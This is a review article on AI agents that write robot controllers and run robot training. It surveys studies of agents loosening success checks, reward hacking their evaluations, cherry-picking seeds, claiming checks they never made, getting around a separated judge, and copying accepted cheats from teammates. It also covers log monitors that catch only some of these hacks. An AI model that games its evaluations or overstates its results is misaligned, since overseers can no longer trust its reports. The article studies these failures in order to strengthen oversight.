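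However, the insertion relied on specialised skills for aligning, touching, inserting and extracting. The agents seem to have contributed mainly by arranging these skills for different requests, such as filling only the even-numbered ports. To make such contributions easier to separate, *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) distinguishes task-specific skills that a human expert supplies from those an agent writes.

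Graph-as-Policy did much worse in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), where it completed none of the real-robot tasks because errors ended the run and the graphs had little logic for recovering. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and used different tasks. Still, a written controller can recover only from failures its code can handle, which is a plausible weakness on unfamiliar tasks.

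Berkeley announced further results in November 2026. 张 (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (*减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*) that researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a real robot and access to a simulator. In under an hour, the model built a simulation of a sponge wiping ink off a metal bar, including how the sponge deforms. Agents used the simulation to write a controller that worked on the real robot. In one test, the robot misjudged the bar's weight and knocked it over. The agents used the video to correct both the simulation and the controller, much as RoboBuilder's agents did.

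Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, has used the approach to analyse its sorting data and update its robots' behaviour. 张 reports a gain of more than 15,000 parcels per robot per year and says that about 30% of the company's US fleet has the update. Chen and colleagues cite an industry standard of 500 items an hour, at which 15,000 parcels would take 30 hours to sort. The gain per robot is modest, but it comes from machines in commercial use and requires no new hardware.

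### Which skills still seem to need reinforcement learning?

Robot controllers written by language models have improved quickly with newer models. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a test of eight tasks on a real two-armed robot, in which the programs ran without a language model. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) covers a system whose agents explore with a real robot, write code and save what works as reusable skills. The system averaged 91.1% on eight real tasks.

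RHO's weaker scores may therefore partly reflect its older models. They also reflect its ban on help at run time. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that rearranges familiar scenes or changes the instructions, RHO reached 45.0%. Claude Opus 5 reached 87.0% in Le Fil Robotique's *OpenRUA* (2026), but it operated the robot during the attempt. Having an agent operate the robot is more flexible than using a finished controller, but slower and more expensive.

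Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its robot-control index, ahead of every system designed for robots. The leader's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, and the robots were still slow.

The written controllers are slow. Graph-as-Policy averaged 67 seconds to pick up and place one item, compared with an industry standard of about 7 seconds. Most of its tasks also involve objects that stay still while the program computes its next action. Chen and colleagues say soft objects, dynamic forces and moving targets need more work, and the sponge test covers only soft objects.

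None of these systems made a legged robot run, kept one balanced on a yoga ball or turned a cube between a robot hand's fingers. Such skills require many corrections per second while the robot makes and breaks contact in ways that are hard to describe with rules, and the agent systems that have achieved them used reinforcement learning. The skills may not require it, since engineers wrote walking controllers by hand long before learned policies became common. No study here let an agent choose which method to use on a walking robot.

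The evidence is less clear for insertion tasks. ENPIRE's agents improved a learned policy on the robot, while Graph-as-Policy used a scripted search, but the two also used different robots, parts and definitions of success. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same robot, the same number of robot hours and the same success detector, then measure first-try success and seconds per insertion.

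Combining a written program with a learned policy can also work. MolmoAct2, a network trained on robot demonstrations, succeeded in 20% of simulated grocery orders when the objects changed places. It succeeded in 66% when Graph-as-Policy first moved the arm above the right object, although Graph-as-Policy alone reached 97%. Similarly, in ENPIRE's pin task, a written program carries the pin to the hole and a learned policy pushes it in.

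## Can an agent's own report of success be trusted?

At the end of a long project, an agent writes a summary, and a busy engineer may read little else. Suppose the agent reports that a robot arm now stacks three cubes in 94% of attempts. That figure could come from an honest mistake, such as a success check that looks at the tower just before it falls. It could come from selective reporting, if the agent trained five policies with different seeds and reported only the best. Or it could come from reward hacking, in which the agent raises the score by manipulating the evaluation. For example, the policy may never have got past 60% under the original success check, and the agent loosened the check until the policy met its target.

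The policy that made the humanoid throw its package was also reward hacking. A policy can only exploit the scoring code as written, whereas an agent can often edit it.

### Broken checks that pass

Honest mistakes by agents are well documented in robotics. HARBOR's agents, working without gates, reported success ten times out of ten for a stage whose video recorder produced no frames. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more damaging case. Its agents practise robot tasks, mostly by writing control programs instead of training policies. One agent, running Claude Opus 5, had to judge for itself whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It wrote a check and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three of these were failures, and in all three nothing had moved.

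The check later declared 699 successes, of which 637 (91%) were false. Each false success ended the attempt when the robot should have grasped again. The agent also recorded the verdict as a fact in its notes, which carried over to every later session. This run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

Three failures are too few to calibrate a check. A check that wrongly accepts 63% of failures would still reject all three about 5% of the time (0.37³).

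People also write faulty success checks. Li, Luo and colleagues describe an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs. One check counted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in the bin. After the corrections, one method's success rate on part of a benchmark rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first.

A run that finishes is also easily mistaken for one that works. In a test by Je-Gal and colleagues, which the same survey describes, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 wrote reinforcement-learning environments for simulated robots. On three tasks (a four-legged walker, a humanoid and an arm lifting a cube), the code ran without error in nine of ten attempts, but none of those attempts produced a successful policy. An agent could truthfully have reported that the environment worked and training had finished.

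### Bad news is more reliable than good news

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents correctly report whether they succeeded. The agents wrote and revised programs for a simulated two-armed robot on 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. They could end an attempt by stating whether they had succeeded. A hidden program checked the physical outcome, and the agents never saw its result. The table, calculated from the published counts, covers the three best configurations.

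| Agent | Success claims that were true | Failure claims that were true | Failed attempts reported as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 54 of 57 | 14 of 15 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 36 of 49 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 30 of 41 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 41 |

Overall, 40 of 42 failure claims were true, compared with 120 of 147 success claims. The other attempts ended without a claim, usually because the agent ran out of time or tool calls.

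About 95% of GPT-6 Astra's success claims were true, partly because it usually succeeded. If it misjudged failures as successes at the same rate on tasks that it solved one time in ten, only about 42% of its success claims would be true. A claim of success therefore deserves the least trust on the hardest tasks.

Studies of ordinary software work also found that agents' false reports mostly overstate success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it classified, or 69.3%, overstated the success of the task. The most common kind described unfinished work as complete.

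Agents may also report checks they never made. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Fable 5 said it had fully read about 100 files but had not opened 22 of them, including the one with the only planted defect. A robot agent could similarly claim to have reviewed every rollout. Wang and colleagues found that agents training a robot's neural network rarely looked at the result. The agent viewed at least one rollout of the policy in training in only 10 of the 40 sessions inspected. These agents used recorded attempts rather than reinforcement learning, but an agent running reinforcement learning also could not report a dragged foot if it had not watched the robot.

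### True numbers that flatter

An agent's report may overstate its success without saying anything false. The best of sixteen seeds did reach its score, though much of its lead was luck. The four-legged robot in Khandelwal and Gupta's study followed its commands more closely by the end, but the agent had removed the stairs from the terrain. Changing the metric can also mislead. For example, an agent asked for a Go1 that runs at 2 m/s might report that the robot covers the 5-metre track without falling and leave out the speed.

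The agent may have had a good reason for each choice. The trouble starts when the summary gives the result without the choice.

Whether such a choice counts as cheating depends on what the task required. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study separate from HARBOR, classifies it as reward hacking when an agent reports its best checkpoint although the task required the final one. If the task had not specified a checkpoint, the same report would make the result look better but would not be cheating. Similarly, reporting the best of five seeds is fine as long as the result is labelled that way.

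### Why an agent can change its own score

The reward design problem scores a policy as F(A(M, R)), where F is the task metric, A the learning algorithm, M the environment and R the reward. In 2023, Eureka's language model could edit only R, so a higher F meant that the policy had improved, at least by that measure. An agent that runs the whole pipeline can also edit M and A, and in some systems it writes F and then the summary. A change to R, M, A or F can raise the score, but only some of those changes make a better robot.

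Li, Luo and colleagues also point out that one edit to the reward, the data or the evaluation script can change both the measurement and the thing it measures. They describe a system that therefore fixes the objective and the evaluation command, and keeps measurement separate from the agents that edit the code. Xiao and colleagues froze ENPIRE's success detector too, but in Prompt-to-Policy a language model writes the judging program.

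An agent can do all of this without intending to deceive. If told to reach a 90% success rate, it looks for changes that raise the number, and changing the evaluation may be the quickest way to do that.

### How often research agents hack their evaluations

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models 38 tasks. The instructions neither requested nor forbade hacking. The models hacked the evaluation in 30.5% of sessions on open-ended research tasks, and in 2.9% on tasks that asked for a specific piece of code. Every model hacked the evaluation on at least three tasks, and the type of task explained much more of the variation in hacking than the choice of model. Huang and colleagues conclude that passing an automated review does not establish that a research claim is valid.

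Robot training resembles the open-ended tasks more than the narrow ones, because the agent decides what to try, how to measure it and what to report. That resemblance is a reason for concern, but 30.5% is not an estimate for robotics, because the sessions lasted at most an hour and the rate depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

Hacking also tended to begin late. In sessions where Huang and colleagues could identify its first sign, that sign appeared a median of 71% of the way through. Honest behaviour early in a session is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do when the deadline approaches and its score is still too low.

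One way to check an agent's report is to have another model read the whole log. *Aligning Autoresearch* tests this with HackBench, a set of 169 logs from machine-learning research in which a monitor must find the exact commands that constitute a hack. The typical log has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Such a monitor would be useful for flagging suspicious runs, but it misses too much to certify a result. Because every log contains a hack, the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would wrongly flag an honest run. In 128 of the logs, a model inserted the hack afterwards, so these hacks may differ from those that agents commit on their own.

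In the same study's preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. A prohibition takes only one sentence and is clearly worth including, but it is not enough by itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 7% of agents working alone broke such a rule on programming problems, and that 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. This matters for robot pipelines such as ENPIRE, where parallel agents copy each other's successful changes, because a change that exploits a faulty detector would look successful.

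Nearly all of this evidence comes from software and machine-learning tasks. No published study appears to have measured how often agents hack their evaluations in robot reinforcement learning. Li, Luo and colleagues say that even for robot programs written by agents, nobody has systematically measured how often a search exploits errors in its evaluator.

Isolated cases show that the problem can occur with robots, but not how often. Wang and colleagues kept their judge in a separate container, but some agents still got around this separation. The developers of FAEA, another system in which a coding agent controls a robot, disqualified two of its solutions. In a benchmark for repairing robot navigation software, a researcher deliberately made 11 repairs that hid a fault without fixing it, and all 11 passed the benchmark's simulated driving tests. A stricter test on the recorded data rejected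 only four of them.

Outsiders often cannot check an agent's report of success. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed what developers of automated research systems publish and found what they call a verification gap. Of 24 systems that could be run, 83% had public code but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only one system had external validation inside its research loop, and it predates language-model agents.

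Ding and colleagues count Eureka among the better-checked systems because it uses training results to choose which rewards to keep. An agent that follows the same procedure but writes its own task metric loses this outside check.

### Are physical trials harder to game?

Success in a physical trial is harder to fake than a score file, because an agent can write "100%" in a file whether or not the robot put the pin in the hole. Physical trials also expose false confidence. Li, Luo and colleagues describe an endoscopy project in which recorded data seemed to support a new robot controller, but on the physical system all 16 insertion attempts failed and ended in an emergency stop.

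However, the success rate depends on a program that uses camera images and force readings to judge whether each attempt succeeded. In ENPIRE, agents wrote that program. The pin detector combines the pin's alignment in the image, the depth of insertion and the force at the gripper, so one bad camera view is less likely to cause a wrong result. Freezing the detector does not remove any error already in it.

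Reports of success depend on measurement elsewhere too. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds but whose method of identifying them was later questioned. The survey by Li, Luo and colleagues also includes a physical machine for dismantling electric-car batteries. In one condition, 11 of its 13 failures were false reports of success. The agent's inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in the battery.

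Even an accurate detector may become less reliable as the robot improves. In a simulated placement task from the same survey, better controller settings raised success from 66.8% to 97.0%. Some of the remaining failures left the object hanging in the air, and a fixed video judge accepted half of these as successes, up from 31.1% before the improvement. Total false successes still fell because failures had become rare, but the better settings had mostly eliminated the failures that the judge could recognise. A laboratory that tests its detector on early attempts may therefore overestimate how accurately the detector will judge a nearly finished policy.

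The agent may also control which physical trials take place. Wang and colleagues had agents practise five tasks on a real two-armed robot and reset the scene between attempts. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that mark, but when a human operator set up ten scenes, only one of the resulting controllers succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four.

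Some of this drop may be luck, as with ENPIRE's target of 50 successes in a row, but the starting positions also differed. When Claude Opus 5 practised pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of its 64 starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. The agent's own resets had made the task easier, even though every practice trial was physically real and a separate evaluator judged the images.

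## What do people still have to specify, check and approve?

An agent that resets its own scenes controls part of its own test, so someone has to decide which choices to keep from it. In the main systems so far, people kept several such choices and also supplied a lot of material that the word "automated" tends to hide:

| System | Task and success measure | Examples and know-how | Work on real robots |
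|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Simulated task, task metric | General tips on rewards, tuned PPO settings | None |
| Text2Reward | Summary of the simulator, goal, success checks | Helper functions, sample rewards, comments on videos | Object tracking, calibration |
| DrEureka | Simulated task, task metric, pass mark for the physics test | Safety instructions, tuned PPO settings | Weighing the cube, tethering the robot, running all trials |
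| Reward Design Agent | Simulated task, success check, instructions for the humanoid | Learning algorithm and its settings | None |
| HARBOR | Scene, robot models, success condition | Templates, reference code, rules of thumb | Camera system, recorded movements, feedback on randomisation |
| ENPIRE | Task description, targets for the success detector | Labelled recordings, basic training code | Assessing the safety, reset and scoring code; running the fleet |

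Ma and colleagues describe DrEureka as a pipeline for sim-to-real transfer "without human intervention". That is accurate from the prompt to the 16 trained policies, but people wrote the safety instructions and set the pass mark for the physics test beforehand, and ran every policy on the robot themselves afterwards. Xiao and colleagues use the same words only for ENPIRE's second stage, which begins after people have recorded examples and assessed the code for resets and scoring. Li and colleagues claim less for HARBOR and list deployment on physical robots among its limitations. In all three cases, the phrase is accurate only for the search for a good policy, not for specification or deployment.

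Writing the specification takes more care than it seems to. For HARBOR's drawer task, the user defined success as the cube staying inside and the drawer being "largely closed", which left the agent to decide how wide a gap to allow. When an agent turns such a definition into code, a person should at least read the thresholds it chose. Lee and colleagues had to write the instructions for their humanoid tasks themselves, because the benchmark had success checks but no written task descriptions.

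Some requirements become apparent only when the robot violates them. Xie and colleagues asked Text2Reward to make a simulated four-legged robot lie down. The instruction did not say which way up the robot should be, so a user had to add that after watching the result. People therefore need to revise a specification after the first rollouts. They could keep revising it until the policy passes, so they should settle the final version before the runs used to judge the policy.

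### Before those runs start

If people write down the task metric and test conditions in advance, they can tell when the target has been changed to suit the policy. For the Go1, the specification might require an average speed of 1.9 to 2.1 m/s over the 5-metre track, with no part of the body touching the floor. The best policy in the DrEureka comparison averaged 1.83 m/s, so it would have failed, even though it beat the human design.

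The specification also has to cover how to score awkward cases, such as dangerous runs. Ma and colleagues scored these as zero in the DrEureka experiment. If they had discarded them as invalid, GPT-4's randomisation without the tested limits would have looked slightly better than the human design.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the reported score. Ma and colleagues report the highest score from ten checkpoints for Eureka, while HARBOR's final score is an average over the last tenth of training.

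The evaluation code should be kept where the agent cannot change it, for example on a separate machine that accepts a policy and returns a score, so that the agent cannot loosen the success check. In AgentHPOBench, Huai and colleagues fixed the data, the metric and the evaluation code. Before scoring, a program checks that every trial is on record and that the metric was extracted correctly.

People also have to decide what the agent or its programs can read. For tests in the RoboCasa365 simulator, Xiao and colleagues removed functions that would have given the control programs the targets' locations or let them reset the scene and retry. They also generated and saved 40 combinations of random seed, room layout and visual style, and tested every method on them. An agent that sees detailed results on a fixed set can still fit its changes to those cases, so a laboratory needs another set whose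 results the agent never sees during the search.

### After the agent reports a winner

Retraining the best-scoring candidate with new random seeds helps show whether its score was partly luck. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) recommends using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and notes that papers rarely report which seeds they used for each.

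A search can also succeed by luck. Eimer and colleagues ran the same random search over three settings five times on a task that requires swinging a simulated pendulum upright. The score (lower is better) averaged 401 with a standard deviation of 363, because some searches found a good configuration and others did not. Retesting one winning configuration with new seeds therefore gives little evidence of how well the agent would do in another search, so showing that an agent is good at tuning requires repeating the whole search.

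There is some evidence that this kind of inflation is modest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compares tuning directly on test data with tuning on separate validation data, over 30 paired runs. The inflation was about as large as the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of network architectures stayed nearly the same. This is reassuring for choosing between architectures, but less so for robot training, where the variation between runs can be large, as it was for Eureka's robot-hand reward.

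Testing a policy on physics and terrain absent from training shows whether it relies on the details of one simulator. It can also reveal that an agent has made the task easier. For example, a test on stairs would have exposed the change Claude made to the DHAV1's terrain. These tests take little compute because they need rollouts but no further training.

Many rollouts do not make up for a narrow set of conditions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that the relevant sample size for claims about unfamiliar objects is the number of objects. A hundred grasps of two new mugs are closer to two samples than to a hundred. Another survey, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), proposes recording which objects, tasks, sites and hands were new, and whether any might have overlapped with the training data.

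Someone should then watch rollouts to catch behaviour that satisfies the metric but not the intention, such as throwing the package. If a policy drags a foot in one rollout out of ten, three random videos have only a 27% chance of showing it, while 29 have a 95% chance. The person should pick the videos at random, not let the agent choose them. Xie and colleagues showed that checking rollouts by eye is practical on a small scale. They had no expert-written rewards for six locomotion tasks, so they watched and judged 100 rollouts of each. Outside judges would have been more convincing, since Xie and colleagues were judging their own system.

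Finally, another person should reproduce the result from the saved files, which catches missing seeds, unrecorded edits and manual steps. The files should include the code and simulator versions, the settings, the trained policy, the raw rollouts and the failed runs. Ding and colleagues also looked for a statement of how each research system selected its reported result, because a single good run is weaker evidence if it was picked from a hundred attempts.

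ENPIRE saves each rollout in a separate directory, so an agent can match each outcome to the change it was testing. But ENPIRE clears old data and logs from the workspace before a normal new session, so a laboratory that copies this design should archive those files first.

### What ten trials can establish

Tests on real robots usually have few trials. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that papers on robot hands typically use 10 to 20 trials per condition and give no confidence intervals. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a paper on comparing robot policies, reports a usual range of 10 to 60 trials for manipulation.

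Suppose a policy succeeds in 6 of 10 trials. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the Wilson interval runs from about 31% to 83%. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives 26% to 88%. At the same observed rate, the Wilson interval narrows to 46% to 72% with 50 trials and 50% to 69% with 100. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts per task for claims about single tasks.

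Comparing two policies takes many more trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. A laboratory would need roughly 350 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Ten trials per policy can reveal a large difference between policies but not a small one, as HARBOR's results show. On the drawer task, the policy trained in IsaacLab succeeded six times on the real robot and the one trained in ManiSkill four times. Two policies with the same true success rate of 50% would differ by at least that much about half the time, so this result doesn't show which simulator is better. On the box task, policies from three simulators each succeeded eight times and the policy from mjlab twice. Two equally good policies would differ that much only about 1% of the time.

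A perfect record is also weaker than it looks. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n.

A robot that succeeds 50 times in a row could still fail up to about 6% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure.

This calculation works only if someone fixes the number of trials beforehand. ENPIRE's agents could keep trying for their streak of 50, and a policy with a true success rate of 95% would reach it after about 240 attempts on average, even if it never improved. A separate test of fixed length after the streak would solve this problem.

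A laboratory can also use a sequential test, which lets it check results as they arrive and corrects for the repeated checks. *Physical AI* cites one that needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods. Continuous scores can save more trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one comparison needed 80 trials when scored as success or failure, but only 18 with a continuous score. For the Go1, distance along the track would work as a continuous score. The laboratory should still report the success rate, because a robot that always falls after 4 metres gets a good distance score.

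These formulas only work if the trials are independent. A badly calibrated camera can ruin all ten trials run in one afternoon, so that together they provide little more information than a single trial. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot policies, reduces such problems by running all the policies from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position. The operator does not know which policy is running. Changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention then affect all the policies about equally.

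### From the simulator to open ground

A penalty in the reward cannot replace a safety limit. In the DrEureka experiment, the dangerous Go1 policies were trained with the same safe reward as the successful ones, and only the randomisation differed.

The limits that matter should therefore sit between the policy and the motors, in code that the agent cannot edit. HARBOR's robots smooth each action on its way to the controller:

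next command = current command + η × EMA(action)

EMA is a moving average that gives the most weight to recent actions, and η scales the size of the step. A sudden jump in the policy's output then reaches the arm as a more gradual change. The controller also needs caps on torque, speed and where the robot may move, because smoothing does not set a maximum.

Sensors can fail too. Twice a second, HARBOR's camera system compares the predicted image with the actual one. If its confidence falls below 0.5, it treats the object as lost and searches for it again. A low confidence score could also pause the robot until the object reappears.

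A laboratory can then widen the conditions in stages. The trial counts below are examples, and a heavier robot or a more public setting would need more trials.

| Stage | Conditions | Requirement for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Feet off the ground or arm clear of objects, low torque | Joints move the right way; the emergency stop works every time |
| Tethered | Low speed, cleared area, operator at the emergency stop | 30 trials without a fall or limit violation |
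| Free in the laboratory | Normal speed on a marked track | 60 trials without a fall or limit violation |
| Wider use | New surfaces, low speed again at first | A fixed number of clean trials on each surface |

By the rule above, 30 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, and 60 put it at about 5%. These are modest assurances, so the emergency stop should stay within reach at every stage. Tethered trials need their own column in the results, since a strap may help the robot balance.

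DrEureka's yoga-ball experiment followed part of this sequence, with a strap in the laboratory and a speed limit outdoors. ENPIRE's robots ran without anyone ready to intervene, because the force-limited gripper stalls harmlessly when an insertion goes wrong. A legged robot has no equivalent safe stop, because it falls if the power is cut mid-stride.

Retraining produces a new policy, so the count of clean trials starts again at zero. When an agent can produce a new policy every hour, repeating the trials for each one takes too much time on the robot. It is more practical to let the agent improve policies in simulation and send only an occasional candidate to the robot.

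### Which approvals are worth the wait?

Approvals slow work the most when they interrupt a fast loop. HARBOR completed its five test stages in 44 minutes. If a person had needed 15 minutes to approve each stage, the total would have risen to almost two hours, and a request sent in the evening could have waited until morning. Approving individual commands would be even slower. Xiao and colleagues turned off per-command approvals for ENPIRE and relied on fixed limits and a restricted workspace instead.

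Reviewing behaviour once per round takes people much less time. In REvolve, an evaluator would need about 12 minutes to watch their share of the clips for one generation if each pair played side by side, while the computing took at least a day. Evaluators could have watched several times as many clips without noticeably slowing the search.

Programs can handle many of the other checks. They can compare the evaluation code with its approved version, retrain the winner with new seeds, run the held-out physics tests and stop a robot that exceeds its limits. Physical trials are harder to speed up. Testing two policies 350 times each would take nearly 12 hours of robot time if each trial, including the reset, took one minute.

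People are most useful for decisions that depend on the project's purpose. Only someone who knows where the robot will work can say whether it may skip the stairs, or whether "largely closed" allows a 1 cm gap. A person should also approve the first run on hardware and each increase in speed or force, because a mistake there can injure someone. These decisions are rare enough that waiting for a person to make them adds little delay.

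The evidence that human review catches errors is encouraging but limited. The best comes from the Gran Turismo experiment, where a person's comments on the policies' behaviour worked far better than a language model's. People seem less reliable when they write code, as the faulty rewards in Booth and colleagues' experiment show, and when they read code they can miss faults such as the one in HARBOR's video recorder. Reviewers are therefore likely to catch more errors if the approval step shows them a rollout than if it shows only a list of code changes.

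None of these experiments tested reviewers by planting known faults and counting how many they found. A laboratory could run this test in simulation by occasionally adding a policy that makes the robot drag a foot, or a success check with a loosened threshold, to the items awaiting approval. If reviewers approve most of the planted faults, the approval step adds delay but little protection.
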